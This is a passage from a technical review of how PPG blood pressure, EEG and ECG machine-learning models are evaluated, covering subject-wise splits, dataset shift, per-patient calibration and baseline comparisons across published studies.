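The percentages are an imperfect measure of what is possible. The share of windows with a match tends to rise with the size of the dataset, because there are more windows to compare. The comparison with heart rate is more informative because it uses the same windows. Two seconds also contain only two or three heartbeats. The networks trained on PulseDB receive ten seconds, and some pairs that match over two seconds might differ over the longer segment.

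The second tool estimates mutual information, which measures how much knowing the signal $X$ reduces the uncertainty about the pressure $Y$. Mehta and colleagues divided it by the total uncertainty, the entropy $H(Y)$:

$$\text{Info-Fraction} = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)} = \frac{H(Y)-H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

A value of 0 means the signal is useless for predicting the pressure, and 1 means it determines the pressure completely. Raw waveforms have too many numbers for this calculation, so each window was first reduced to a small set of features. Some were hand-designed, such as heart rate and the steepness of the pulse's rise. Others came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses the waveform into 20 numbers and can rebuild the original from them.

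For SBP, the hand-designed features had an Info-Fraction of 9.5% on MIMIC and 9.8% on Aurora-BP, where they also included the delay between the ECG and the pulse. Heart rate alone gave 4.1% on MIMIC. The autoencoder features reached 12.9% on MIMIC and 8.7% on Aurora-BP. For estimating heart rate, the same features reached 92.2% on MIMIC and 93.1% on Aurora-BP.

An Info-Fraction of 10% does not mean that the PPG explains 10% of the variation in pressure. If the features and the pressure are jointly normal, features that explain a share $R^2$ of the variance have

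$$I(X;Y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-R^2), \qquad H(Y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e\,\sigma^2)$$

With a standard deviation of 20 mmHg, features that explained half the variance would have an Info-Fraction of only about 8%. So the low percentages for blood pressure are compatible with a moderately useful signal, but not with the near-perfect estimates that some papers report.

The features may also omit small details that matter for pressure, because compressing a signal can only lose information and the autoencoder learned to rebuild the waveform, not to predict pressure. Mehta and colleagues suggest their results may arise because the PPG lacks the information or because current sensors are too noisy to capture it. They do not claim to have proved the task impossible.

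### From intensive care to a quiet room

Weber-Boisvert, Gosselin and Sandberg (2023), in *Intensive care photoplethysmogram datasets and machine-learning for blood pressure estimation*, tested whether the relation between pulse and pressure differs between groups of patients. They compared the UCI dataset, drawn from intensive care recordings in MIMIC, with PPG-BP, which covers 219 patients at a hospital in Guilin, China. The PPG-BP patients rested for ten minutes and sat with their arms on a desk, and the reference readings came from a cuff.

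The datasets show a signal shift. About two-thirds of the 31 pulse features calculated differed significantly between them, even after adjustment for heart rate. The intensive care dataset had narrower, more pointed pulses, and 28% of its segments had a heart rate above 90 beats per minute, compared with 8% in PPG-BP.

UCI and PPG-BP had similar distributions of SBP, so label shift can explain little of the change in the SBP estimates. The relation between the features and SBP, however, differed greatly between the two datasets. The three features most strongly correlated with SBP in PPG-BP had correlations of about 0.5 in magnitude there, but at most 0.09 in UCI. Another feature, the ratio of the heights of two bumps in the pulse's second derivative, had a correlation with SBP of 0.24 in UCI and −0.28 in PPG-BP, so a model that learned from UCI that this ratio rises with SBP would be wrong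 about PPG-BP.

Weber-Boisvert and colleagues then trained a support vector regression model (an older method that fits a smooth curve to the features) on each dataset and tested it on both. Their $R^2$ gives extra weight to unusually high and low pressures.

| Trained on | Tested on | $R^2$ | Correlation | MAE (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPG-BP | PPG-BP | 0.63 | 0.63 | 13.96 |
| PPG-BP | UCI | −0.07 | 0.09 | 21.03 |
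| UCI | UCI | 0.31 | 0.42 | 16.66 |
| UCI | PPG-BP | 0.12 | 0.45 | 16.68 |

The model trained on PPG-BP did worse on UCI than a constant prediction would have, which fits the abstract's description of a practically complete loss of predictive power for all models. The model trained on UCI does not fit that description, because its correlation and MAE were almost the same on the seated patients as on its own data. It ranked people about as well as before, but its estimates stayed close to the average, with a standard deviation of only 5.74 mmHg, so it greatly underestimated the differences between people.

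The scores within each dataset are probably somewhat too good. The team chose the features and settings for PPG-BP on the same 211 people that it used for the final score. UCI has no patient identifiers, so records from one patient may have been in both the training and test sets. The reversed and vanishing correlations do not depend on either problem, and they are the best evidence here of a relation shift. The cause of that shift is less certain. Intensive care patients often receive drugs that act on the arteries, which could explain it, but the two datasets also used different sensors and reference instruments.

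### Four external datasets

Moulaeifard and colleagues repeated this kind of test with deep networks. They trained XResNet1d101 on parts of PulseDB and tested it on the four datasets in González and colleagues' benchmark. Sensors and UCI come from the MIMIC archives, PPGBP is a processed version of the Guilin dataset, and BCG comes from a laboratory.

The table gives the SBP error in mmHg for the networks trained and selected for new patients. The second column gives the earth mover's distance that Moulaeifard and Bench calculated between the SBP values in the dataset and those in the VitalDB training data. This distance is the average amount by which the values in one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other.

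| Test data | Distance from VitalDB (mmHg) | Trained on VitalDB | Trained on MIMIC | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCG | 5.95 | 10.05 | 17.14 | 14.99 |
| PPGBP | 12.54 | 18.69 | 35.66 | 25.03 |
| UCI | 16.04 | 25.05 | 40.60 | 24.73 |
| Sensors | 18.82 | 18.45 | 35.66 | 21.15 |

The VitalDB network had an error of 12.70 mmHg on new patients from VitalDB. Its error was lower on BCG, where pressures vary less, and much higher on the other three datasets. An external test can give a smaller error than a test within one dataset, so its result also needs a baseline.

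The error tends to rise with the distance between the blood pressure distributions, and Moulaeifard and colleagues conclude that differences between these distributions may be a dominant cause of the failures. The distances are almost the same as the differences in average SBP. For example, SBP averages 115.5 mmHg in VitalDB and 134.4 mmHg in Sensors, a difference of 18.9 mmHg. So a simpler description is that the network's estimates stay too close to the pressures it was trained on, and the error grows as the new patients' average moves away from them.

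A constant estimate has the same problem, so it is a useful comparison. If the pressures are roughly normally distributed, predicting VitalDB's average for everyone would give an MAE of about 13 mmHg on BCG, 19 on PPGBP and 23 on Sensors. The VitalDB network's errors were 3 to 5 mmHg lower on BCG and Sensors. On PPGBP, which recorded seated patients in Guilin, they were less than 1 mmHg lower, so the network did barely better there than if it had ignored the signal.

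The distance does not fully explain the errors. Sensors is furthest from VitalDB, but the error was higher on UCI. The MIMIC part of PulseDB has an average SBP only 8 mmHg above VitalDB's, yet the VitalDB network had an error of 20.29 mmHg there. In their later study, Moulaeifard and Bench also found that the datasets ranked differently by error than by distance, and they point to other differences such as segment length. PPGBP's segments last 2.1 seconds, while those of the other three last 5 seconds.

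The network trained on MIMIC had an error of 15.47 mmHg on new MIMIC patients in PulseDB but more than 35 mmHg on Sensors and UCI, which come from the same hospital's archives. On Sensors, always predicting MIMIC's average would have given an error of about 20 mmHg. Differences in hospital or patient type don't easily explain the poor results on Sensors and UCI. The shorter segments and different signal processing may have produced inputs that the network handled badly. But the VitalDB network received the same inputs and did far better, so the MIMIC network must have been unusually sensitive to them.

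Moulaeifard and Bench found that chance also plays a part. Networks with the same design and training data can perform almost equally on new patients from VitalDB but differ widely on other datasets, a problem known as underspecification. Averaging five networks helped on some datasets. On PPGBP, it lowered the SBP error from 19.20 to 16.82 mmHg for networks that also estimate their own variance. On Sensors, a single network with random parts switched off did slightly better than the five-network average.

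The networks' uncertainty estimates also understated how much their errors had grown. When Moulaeifard and Bench moved a network without such random switching from VitalDB to PPGBP, its estimated uncertainty rose by 15%, from 10.92 to 12.58 mmHg, while its error rose by about 50%, from 12.83 to 19.33 mmHg.

### Reweighting the training data

If label shift were the main cause, a developer could correct for it by giving more weight to training segments whose pressures are common among the new patients. Moulaeifard and colleagues tried this. They divided the pressures into bins and gave each training segment in bin $i$ the weight

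$$w_i = \max\!\left(1, \frac{h_{\text{test},i}}{h_{\text{train},i}}\right)$$

where $h$ is the share of segments in that bin. If 4% of the training segments and 12% of the test segments have an SBP around 150 mmHg, errors on those training segments count three times. The method needs the overall distribution of pressures in the new group, which a clinic might know, but no readings matched to individual signals.

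Reweighting lowered the SBP error by an average of 0.36 mmHg within PulseDB and 2.66 mmHg on the external datasets. But the error fell in only 53% of the cases within PulseDB and 55% of the external ones, counting SBP and DBP separately.

The results differ greatly between training sources, which the external average does not show. Each row of the table covers 12 SBP results, from three ways of selecting the training data, each tested on four datasets.

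| Training data | Results that improved | Average change in SBP error (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 10 of 12 | −10.3 |
| VitalDB | 6 of 12 | −1.3 |
| Both | 5 of 12 | +3.7 |

Almost all the improvement was in the networks trained on MIMIC, which started with the largest errors. For one of them, the error on UCI fell from 43.72 to 20.39 mmHg, but for a network trained on both sources, it rose from 32.47 to 45.83 mmHg. Four of the 36 results got worse by more than 10 mmHg.

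Reweighting is the right correction if only $p(y)$ has changed. Its erratic results suggest that $p(x \mid y)$ also differs between the datasets, which agrees with the reversed correlations that Weber-Boisvert and colleagues found. The test was imperfect because the formula never lowers a weight below 1, so it corrects only part of a label shift. Random differences between training runs may also explain some of the changes.

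The best combination was reweighting with VitalDB training data that included all the patients available for the AAMI test's training set. Its SBP errors were 17.03 mmHg on Sensors, 19.76 on UCI, 17.18 on PPGBP and 10.01 on BCG. On Sensors and BCG, these errors are about the same as those of a similar network trained on those datasets. However, a developer would have had to know in advance which combination to choose.

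### What has helped on new patients?

Many recent papers propose ways to make networks work better for new users, but the label "calibration-free" is not enough to show that a method succeeds. *UTransBPNet for cuffless and calibration-free blood pressure estimation under dynamic conditions* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports an SBP error of 4.38 mmHg on MIMIC data. A network with the same name had an error of 12.46 mmHg in the subject-wise test on VitalDB described earlier.

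In the benchmark by Moulaeifard and colleagues, adding training patients from a second dataset barely reduced the error on the same test patients from the first. Adding MIMIC patients to the VitalDB training set raised the number of training patients from 1,158 to 2,217 and lowered the SBP error on new VitalDB patients from 12.70 to 12.58 mmHg. Adding VitalDB patients to the MIMIC training set lowered the error on new MIMIC patients from 15.47 to 15.45 mmHg. On three of the four external datasets, the network trained on both sources did worse than the one trained on VitalDB alone.

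So doubling the number of patients barely helped here, but the added patients came from a different hospital, and a thousand more from the same hospital might have helped more. Dataset size matters more when datasets are small. Potail and colleagues note that, in the benchmark by González and colleagues, deep networks beat simpler models only on the largest dataset, while models with hand-designed features did best on the two smaller ones.

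*Benchmarking and Enhancing PPG-Based Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Methods* added age, sex and body mass index to five networks. The data came from healthy adults with normal blood pressure in MIMIC and VitalDB. The networks trained on 529 people, and the calibration-free test used 62 others. The table gives the SBP error in mmHg without and with the added details.

| Network | Familiar patients | New patients |
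|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 5.39 / 5.35 | 6.62 / 6.70 |
| ResNet18 | 5.57 / 5.38 | 6.60 / 6.45 |
| Inception | 6.01 / 4.75 | 6.39 / 6.34 |
| S4 | 6.83 / 7.10 | 6.82 / 6.97 |
| LeNet | 6.64 / 6.76 | 6.67 / 6.61 |

The abstract highlights the Inception network, whose error fell by about a fifth on familiar patients and by 0.05 mmHg on new patients. No network's error on new patients changed by more than 0.15 mmHg.

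The personal details probably let the networks identify individual patients. With ages from 18 to 65, two sexes and a body mass index between 18.5 and 25 to one decimal place, there are about 6,300 possible combinations, so most of the 529 training patients would have a unique one. A network can learn to link that combination to the patient's usual blood pressure. The paper suggests that the networks overfitted to such patient-specific patterns.

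This result seems to contradict the smartwatch study by Kaetheeswaran and colleagues, in which removing personal details raised the error on new people by almost 4 mmHg. The populations may explain the difference. The smartwatch study included people up to 75 with widely varying blood pressures, so age and weight could help predict who had high blood pressure. The other study excluded everyone with high blood pressure or an unusual weight. A fair test of personal details would need a varied population and far more than the smartwatch study's 40 people.

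*Generalizable Blood Pressure Estimation from Multi-Wavelength PPG Using Curriculum-Adversarial Learning* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the domain adversarial training that Wang and colleagues had suggested. This method trains one part of the network to identify the person and the rest to make that part fail, so that the network learns to ignore identity. The paper combines this with curriculum learning, in which the network first learns to distinguish people with high blood pressure from the rest, then gradually moves on to exact values.

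The dataset has 180 people, and they held out a fifth. The table shows what each method contributed, in mmHg.

| Training method | SBP error | DBP error |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16.1 | 7.2 |
| Adversarial only | 17.1 | 7.1 |
| Curriculum only | 14.3 | 7.1 |
| Both | 14.2 | 6.4 |

Nearly all the improvement in SBP error came from the curriculum. Adversarial training alone increased the SBP error by 1 mmHg, and adding it to the curriculum reduced the error by 0.1 mmHg. Adversarial training may have helped with DBP, where the combination's error was 0.7 mmHg lower than the curriculum's alone. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of only 33 people, so chance could account for differences of this size.

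This method may also help little, because the features that identify a person, such as the effect of stiff arteries on the pulse, partly overlap with those that indicate high blood pressure. Removing everything that identifies people would therefore remove useful information as well. In the dataset that Liang and colleagues used, each person has one short recording with the reference readings taken right after it, so the network cannot learn which features are specific to the person and which reflect blood pressure. Data with large pressure changes within each person would be a better test.

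Pretraining lets a network learn general features from many PPG recordings without blood pressure labels before it trains on a smaller labelled set. In *CAP*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) pretrained a network on 5-minute recordings from 2,279 emergency patients, matching each recording with a summary of the patient's medical record. Such a network might learn to recognise signs of long-term illness in the pulse, which could help it estimate a new patient's usual pressure. But their blood pressure result on PulseDB comes from a random split, so it doesn't show whether this helps with new patients.

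*Change Point--Aware Evaluation and Re-Calibration of PPG-Based Blood Pressure Estimation* compares pretrained networks with one trained from scratch, using separate patients for testing. It also measures errors during unstable periods, when SBP is above 180 mmHg or mean arterial pressure is below 65 mmHg. These periods make up about 12% of the test segments, so they have little effect on the overall average. Several networks did substantially worse around abrupt changes in pressure. A pretraining method could therefore lower the average error on new patients and still fail when accurate readings matter most.

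## Does the same difference appear in ECG, EEG and other signals?

The same difference appears in other signals, and it can be much larger than in blood pressure estimation. In *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024) trained a network to detect Alzheimer's disease from EEG. Its accuracy was 99.8% on people whose data it had trained on and 53.0% on new people, where guessing would give 50%. When they trained another network to detect epileptic seizures, accuracy fell much less, from 79.1% to 65.1%.

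A model that recognises a person can predict their diagnosis, as in the Parkinson's example. Recognising the person is not enough to predict seizures, sleep stages or types of heartbeat, because these change within a person.

The per-patient baseline puts a number on this. In a classification task, it assigns every segment to the patient's most common class. If patient $i$ supplies $n_i$ segments and a share $p_{ik}$ of them belongs to class $k$, the baseline's accuracy is

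$$A = \frac{\sum_i n_i \max_k p_{ik}}{\sum_i n_i}$$

A patient's diagnosis is the same in every segment, so the largest share is 1 and the accuracy is 100%. If half of each patient's segments come from seizures, the accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing. Blood pressure falls between these two cases.

### Alzheimer's disease from two seconds of EEG

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Brookshire and colleagues used EEG recordings from 98 patients of a memory clinic in California. Half had dementia due to Alzheimer's disease, and half had memory complaints but no measurable impairment. The team cut each five-minute recording, made at rest with open eyes, into 2-second segments, which gave up to 150 segments per person.

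They took a convolutional network from a published study of Parkinson's disease and left its design unchanged. With a random split by segment, its accuracy came close to 100% within 15 passes through the training data. With a subject-wise split, accuracy stayed low throughout training and ended at 53.0% (95% confidence interval 43.1% to 64.8%), which is compatible with guessing.

The patients with Alzheimer's disease were on average ten years older than the others. A network could therefore have gained some accuracy on new people just by detecting signs of age in the EEG, but this one apparently did not.

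Brookshire and colleagues also reviewed 63 deep learning studies that used EEG to detect neurological or psychiatric conditions. Only 17 of them (27%) clearly kept each person's data in a single set. Another 39 split the data by segment, three used both methods, and four did not describe the split clearly. Splitting by segment was justified in some of the 39 because they trained a separate seizure detector for each patient. That justification does not apply to studies that diagnose conditions such as depression or Parkinson's disease.

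### Forty-six studies of one dementia dataset

EEG may still be useful for detecting Alzheimer's disease despite the 53.0% result. *The AHEPA EEG benchmark* (Miltiadous, Ntetska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 46 studies that all used the same public dataset. The dataset contains 12 to 14 minutes of EEG, recorded with closed eyes, from 36 people with Alzheimer's disease, 23 with frontotemporal dementia and 29 healthy people.

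They sorted the studies into three tiers by the quality of their tests. Studies in the strictest tier tested on new people, repeated the test with different groups of people, and kept the test data out of every modelling decision. Studies in the middle tier also tested on new people but had other weaknesses, such as relying on a single split. Studies in the weakest tier had the same people in both the training and test sets, used test data to choose features or settings, or described their method too vaguely to check. The table gives the average accuracy in each tier.

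| Tier | Alzheimer's disease or healthy | Frontotemporal dementia or healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 82% | 75% |
| Middle | 89% | 92% |
| Weakest | 97% | 94% |
| Always guessing the larger group | 55% | 56% |

For Alzheimer's disease, the tier accounted for 52% of the variance in accuracy between studies. The choice of model seemed to matter less. Convolutional networks were among the best methods across all studies, but traditional methods had the highest average accuracy (85.3%) in the strictest tier. That average comes from only two studies, so it shows at most that deep networks are not clearly better.

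The high scores in the weakest tier also have causes other than shared patients. One study there reported 98.2% accuracy with leave-one-subject-out evaluation, but Miltiadous and colleagues placed it in that tier because the test subjects were not clearly kept out of model tuning. In the middle tier, the problem is small test sets. Holding out a fifth of the 65 people leaves only 13 for testing, and two studies that each used a single split of this kind reported 70.5% and 95.9%.

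Even the strictest studies did far better than Brookshire's network. Their task was probably easier, because they compared patients with healthy people rather than with other visitors to a memory clinic. Many teams had also designed their methods for this dataset, whereas Brookshire and colleagues deliberately left their network untuned, so some of the 82% may reflect years of trial and error on the same 88 people.

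### What can still go wrong with a subject-wise split?

In *Subject-Wise Depression Screening from Eight-Channel Resting-State EEG*, Ugail, Howard and colleagues (2026) used an ensemble of decision trees to distinguish people with major depression from healthy people. The inputs were the strength of the brain waves in five frequency bands and the differences between the left and right sides of the head. The ensemble's balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies in the two groups, was 93.5%. Four neural networks scored between 86.0% and 90.7%.

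To prevent leaks, the team split the data by subject and calculated all scaling factors from the training subjects only, so the score cannot come from recognising people in the training data. They repeated the split ten times and averaged the outputs over each test subject's segments to reach one diagnosis per person.

But the dataset is small, with 31 people with depression and 25 without, and each test covered about 13 of them. A single wrong diagnosis changes the balanced accuracy by at least 7 percentage points. The published 95% interval, from 89.6% to 96.8%, describes how much the average of ten repeats on the same 56 people might vary. If a classifier diagnosed 52 of 56 people correctly in a single test, a standard 95% interval would run from 83% to 97%.

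The two groups may also differ in ways that have nothing to do with depression. The public dataset does not include information on medication. If many of the patients took antidepressants, the classifier may have learned to detect the drugs' effects on the EEG. The recordings also mix open and closed eyes, and a difference in that mix could make the groups easier for the classifier to distinguish. A subject-wise split would not reveal either problem, just as it would not reveal that a model detects age instead of disease. Ugail and colleagues did not run an external test, which they describe as essential before anyone claims broader clinical usefulness.

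In this dataset, the patient identifier "S1" refers to one person in the depression folder and a different person in the healthy folder. A program that relied on these labels alone would treat them as one person and might average their results into a single diagnosis. Ugail and colleagues added the group name to each label to keep the patients separate.

### Atrial fibrillation in DeepBeat

In DeepBeat, a public dataset of 25-second PPG segments from a wrist device, the label for atrial fibrillation mostly stays the same within a patient, even though this irregular heart rhythm can come and go. The segments with atrial fibrillation come from patients awaiting cardioversion, a treatment that restores a normal rhythm, and the dataset's creators labelled these segments by patient rather than one at a time. Most of the other segments come from people taking an exercise stress test.

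Moulaeifard, Coquelin and colleagues re-split the dataset by subject because they judged that the original split overstated performance. They also removed overlapping segments, which cut the total from over 3 million to about 137,000.

| Set | People, original | Atrial fibrillation, original | People, new | Atrial fibrillation, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 137 | 45% of segments | 88 | 38% of segments |
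| Validation | 16 | 9% | 26 | 38% |
| Test | 22 | 24% | 24 | 38% |

After the new split, the best AUC was 0.87 according to the text of their paper, although their results table lists 0.85.

The original sets contained 137, 16 and 22 people, which adds up to exactly the 175 people in the dataset. The original split therefore probably kept people separate too, so this is probably not a comparison between familiar and new patients. The overstatement more likely came from the other problems that Moulaeifard, Coquelin and colleagues describe: a very small test set, overlapping segments and uneven shares of atrial fibrillation. They trained one network, XResNet1d50, on both versions, and its F1 score was 0.69 each time. The F1 score combines the share of atrial fibrillation segments that a network detects with the share of its alarms that are correct.

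The new test set also has a weakness, because its estimate of how often a network raises a false alarm depends on only five people. They are the only ones of its 24 people who do not have atrial fibrillation, and they supply 9,580 segments.

DeepBeat also shows how recording conditions can differ between groups. A network could separate the two groups by signs of exercise, such as a fast pulse or arm movement, without examining the rhythm. A model that used hand-designed features, including measures of how irregular the heartbeats were, had an AUC of only 0.52, barely better than guessing. Irregular beats are the defining sign of atrial fibrillation, so the deep networks may have relied on something else, though noise in the wrist recordings and wrong labels could also have made the hand-designed features less useful. Moulaeifard, Coquelin and colleagues conclude that the deep networks' performance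 cannot be attributed to atrial fibrillation alone.

### Two traditions in heartbeat classification

In heartbeat classification, the label can change from one beat to the next. The most widely used test data come from the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, which has 48 half-hour ECG recordings from the 1970s. An AAMI standard groups the beats into five classes:

- normal beats
- supraventricular ectopic beats, which start outside the heart's normal pacemaker but above the main chambers
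- ventricular ectopic beats, which start in the main chambers
- fusion beats, which blend a normal beat with a ventricular one
- beats of unknown type

*A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification* (Silva, Silva and colleagues, 2025) notes that the standard does not specify how to divide the data. Many researchers split the beats at random, which is called intra-patient evaluation. In 2004, de Chazal and colleagues proposed inter-patient evaluation, which uses separate patients for training and testing. Both are still used, and *TransECG-SSL* (2026) cites reviews that found inter-patient evaluation less common and more demanding.

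In *DeepArrhythmia*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained the same published convolutional network under both splits and showed how much the choice of split affects its recall, the share of beats in a class that the network correctly identified.

| Class | Recall, random split | Recall, new patients |
|---|---|---|
| Supraventricular ectopic beats | 90.0% | 9.7% |
| Fusion beats | 87.5% | 0.5% |

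These falls are larger than the one for Alzheimer's disease, even though the label can change from beat to beat within a patient. Most patients have mainly normal beats, so a per-patient baseline would miss nearly all of their abnormal ones. Recognising the patient therefore cannot explain the high recall by itself. The network probably learned what each patient's abnormal beats look like, which does not help with other patients. If most beats of a rare class came from a few patients, recognising those patients would also help.

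Overall accuracy makes the problem hard to see because about 88% of the test beats are normal. On new patients, the network classified about 84% of all beats correctly, a smaller share than a program would have got right by labelling every beat as normal.

### Why some heartbeats are harder to recognise in new patients

A ventricular ectopic beat is usually wide and misshapen, whoever the patient is. A supraventricular ectopic beat has almost the same shape as the patient's normal beats and stands out mainly because it comes early. Whether a beat is early depends on the patient's usual rhythm, so the same interval between beats can be normal in one person and abnormal in another.

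The results on new patients fit this explanation. Li and colleagues built a system in which a language model reads the ECG with the help of measuring tools. Its F1 score for ventricular beats was above 0.78 on all four datasets. For supraventricular beats, it was 0.39 on MIT-BIH and between 0.67 and 0.85 on the others. On MIT-BIH, the system classified 64% of the supraventricular beats as normal but still classified 95% of all beats correctly.

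A model can partly adjust to a new patient without any labels. One of the system's measuring tools compares the time between beats with the rest of the recording, and also takes other measurements of rhythm and shape. Removing this tool lowered the system's average F1 score across the classes on MIT-BIH from 0.59 to 0.35. An older method with hand-designed features of rhythm and shape scored 0.52, while the six deep networks in the comparison scored between 0.36 and 0.44.

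*Transport What Shares the Conduction Pathway* (2026) separates what is specific to a patient from what a whole dataset shares. The method adapts a trained heartbeat classifier to each new patient, using reference beats from that patient's recording. On MIT-BIH, this raised the performance score by 11.54 percentage points. Almost the entire gain disappeared when the adaptation used the average of the other patients in the dataset instead, so 99.4% of it was specific to the patient. On INCART, another ECG dataset, however, 72.3% of the gain came from features that the patients shared, such as the device and electrode placement.

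Testing on a different dataset can reduce accuracy further, as it did for blood pressure. After training on MIT-BIH, the system by Li and colleagues classified 95% of beats correctly in new MIT-BIH patients, but only 55% in both INCART and a dataset of surgical patients from VitalDB. Labelling every beat as normal would have been correct for about 87% of beats in INCART and 68% in the VitalDB dataset.

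### Seizures in familiar and new patients

Brookshire and colleagues studied about 128 hours of EEG from 14 patients with epilepsy, which included 47 seizures. For each patient, they selected equal amounts of seizure and seizure-free EEG. They turned the signals into images that show the strength of each frequency over time, and cut these into 1.5-second pieces. A published convolutional network then classified each piece.

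Half of each patient's data came from seizures, so the per-patient baseline has an accuracy of 50%. Recognising the patient therefore gives no advantage by itself, and the fall from 79.1% to 65.1% must have another cause.

Seizures may look different in different people, and the network may have learned each patient's own pattern. The seizures lasted about a minute on average, or roughly 40 pieces each, so the network could also have matched test pieces to training pieces from the same seizure. Brookshire and colleagues mention both possibilities, but their experiment cannot distinguish between them. Holding out whole seizures from patients in the training set would do so.

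Patient-specific detectors train on earlier seizures from the person who will use them, so learning that person's pattern is the purpose of the training, not a flaw in the test. But these detectors must detect future seizures, so a fair test should hold out whole seizures. The 79.1% is probably too high even for this use, because the test pieces came from seizures that were partly in the training data.

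Patient-specific detectors also need labelled seizures before they can be used, and the 14 patients had only three or four each on average. Brookshire and colleagues think training detectors that work on new patients is more realistic. The relevant figure for those detectors is 65.1% (95% interval 61.3% to 69.1%), although it comes from only 14 people.

### What predicts a large or small difference?

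The difference can be largest when each person's label is fixed and the signal contains little usable information about the disease. The network then classifies people from the training data almost perfectly but does about as well as guessing on new people, as with Brookshire's Alzheimer's data. The difference is smaller when the network can detect the disease in new people.

When the label changes, the size of the difference depends on how similar each class looks in different people. It was very large for supraventricular beats, which can be recognized only by comparison with the patient's own rhythm, and moderate for seizures. It was small in the phone sensor data that Saeb and colleagues studied, probably because most people walk or climb stairs in similar ways.

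The difference can also disappear if the model learns little about individual patients, as LeNet1D did on part of PulseDB. A small difference therefore does not prove that a model is good, since a model that guesses does equally badly on patients from its training data and new patients.

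## When is a test with per-patient calibration the right one?

A calibrated test on new patients is the right one for a device that people will calibrate with a cuff before use. A calibration-free test leaves out information that such a device would have, and the difference in error can be large. *Change Point--Aware Evaluation and Re-Calibration of PPG-Based Blood Pressure Estimation* reports an SBP error of 13.79 mmHg for a network without calibration on the 279 patients in PulseDB's calibration-free test. On the same patients, a different network that received a new reference reading every two hours had an error of 9.33 mmHg. That is about as low as XResNet1d101's 9.43 mmHg on patients who had each supplied hundreds of training segments.

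Some of the reduction in error comes from the reference readings, so the lower error does not prove that the PPG was useful. A calibrated device therefore has to do better than a predictor that repeats the last cuff reading.

### The case for calibration

Most cuffless devices need calibration with a cuff, typically every week or month, according to MDedge's *cuffless blood pressure monitors still numbers game*. Samsung's watch app, for instance, asks for three cuff readings every 28 days. Its users will never rely on it without those readings, so a calibration-free error is of little use to them. They already know roughly what their blood pressure is from the cuff, and they need the watch to measure the change since then.

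The pulse-timing equation shows why even one reading can help a lot. The properties that differ between people can be collected into a single constant $C_i$ for person $i$:

$$P = C_i - \frac{2}{\alpha}\ln T, \qquad C_i = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\!\left(\frac{2r\rho D^2}{hE_0}\right)$$

A cuff reading $P_0$, taken when the travel time is $T_0$, determines $C_i$ without anyone having to measure the arteries. Later pressures then follow from the travel time alone:

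$$P = P_0 + \frac{2}{\alpha}\ln\frac{T_0}{T}$$

Persons A and B in the earlier example both had travel times of 100 milliseconds. One cuff reading from each lets the device start from 140 mmHg for A and 116 for B. If both travel times then fall to 95 milliseconds, the device adds 6 mmHg to each estimate. A calibrated device will still make some errors, because real arteries do not follow the equation exactly and $\alpha$ also varies somewhat between people.

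This argument does not cover devices for people who have no cuff, such as a watch that screens the general public for high blood pressure. Those devices need a calibration-free test.

### How to build a fair test

In *Exploring the Limitations of Blood Pressure Estimation Using the Photoplethysmography Signal*, Dias, Cardenas and colleagues (2024) ran a test that meets most of the requirements. They used recordings of 1,068 surgical patients from VitalDB and kept each patient's data in a single set. Their network has two identical branches, one for the PPG recorded at calibration and one for the new PPG. It combines their outputs with the calibration values of SBP and DBP to estimate the new blood pressure. The two recordings were between 3 minutes and 2 hours apart, with the minimum set because recordings made closer together might have been too similar.

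Besides keeping patients separate, the test should calibrate with the same number and type of readings as the product, such as three cuff readings if that is what users will take. Dias and colleagues calibrated with an arterial line, which is more accurate than a cuff, so their result may be somewhat better than a cuff-calibrated device could achieve.

The test data should all come after the calibration and run until the next one is due, because a device that needs recalibration every 28 days still has to be accurate on day 27. Blood pressure also has to change during the test by amounts that users would want to know about. Dias and colleagues left out pairs in which systolic pressure differed by more than 60 mmHg. Such pairs were probably rare, since the differences had a standard deviation of about 21 mmHg, but a change that large would matter a lot to a doctor.

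Calibration readings should not count towards the score. If a test set contains a reading that also served as the calibration value, the right answer for that reading is "no change", and a model that can see which readings are for calibration could learn to give this answer. In *Context-Augmented, Session-Calibrated Blood Pressure Tracking from Photoplethysmography*, an October 2026 study, Adewumi and Oladunni checked for this problem in data from Microsoft's Aurora project. Readings labelled as calibration differed from the starting value by 6.8 mmHg on average, compared with 9.9 mmHg for the others. The labels therefore revealed less about the right answer than they could have, but the team still removed 1,337 later calibration readings from its main test.

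### Repeating the last cuff reading

A last-reading baseline repeats the most recent cuff reading until the next calibration, without using the PPG. It is more realistic than the per-patient baseline, which needs enough data to calculate a patient's usual level.

How hard this baseline is to beat depends on how much blood pressure changes. Write $b$ for the calibration reading, $y$ for a later pressure and $c$ for the correlation between them across all pairs. If $b$ and $y$ have the same mean and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the variance of the baseline's error is

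$$\text{Var}(y-b) = 2\sigma^2(1-c)$$

A global baseline, which ignores the patient, has an error variance of $\sigma^2$, so repeating the last reading is better only if $c$ is above 0.5.

In the data used by Dias and colleagues, SBP had a standard deviation of 17.69 mmHg and $c$ was 0.31. With these values, the formula gives an error standard deviation of 20.8 mmHg, and they measured 20.75 mmHg. The last-reading baseline had an MAE of 16.23 mmHg, while predicting the average for everyone would have given about 14.1 mmHg. The last reading did worse because blood pressure changes so much during surgery.

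A stronger baseline moves the reading part of the way towards the population mean $\mu$. It predicts $\mu + c(b-\mu)$, and its errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{1-c^2}$, which here corresponds to an MAE of about 13.4 mmHg.

The network's SBP error was 9.20 mmHg, 43% below the last-reading baseline and about 31% below the stronger baseline. This is good evidence that a PPG can help track blood pressure in new patients after calibration. But the standard deviation of the error was 11.82 mmHg, above the AAMI limit of 8 mmHg.

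Calibration also did not make up for information missing from the PPG. Dias and colleagues trained the same type of network on the arterial pressure curve, rescaled to remove the pressure values. Using only the curve's shape and the calibration reading, the network had an SBP error of 4.97 mmHg.

### When a 6 mmHg error adds nothing

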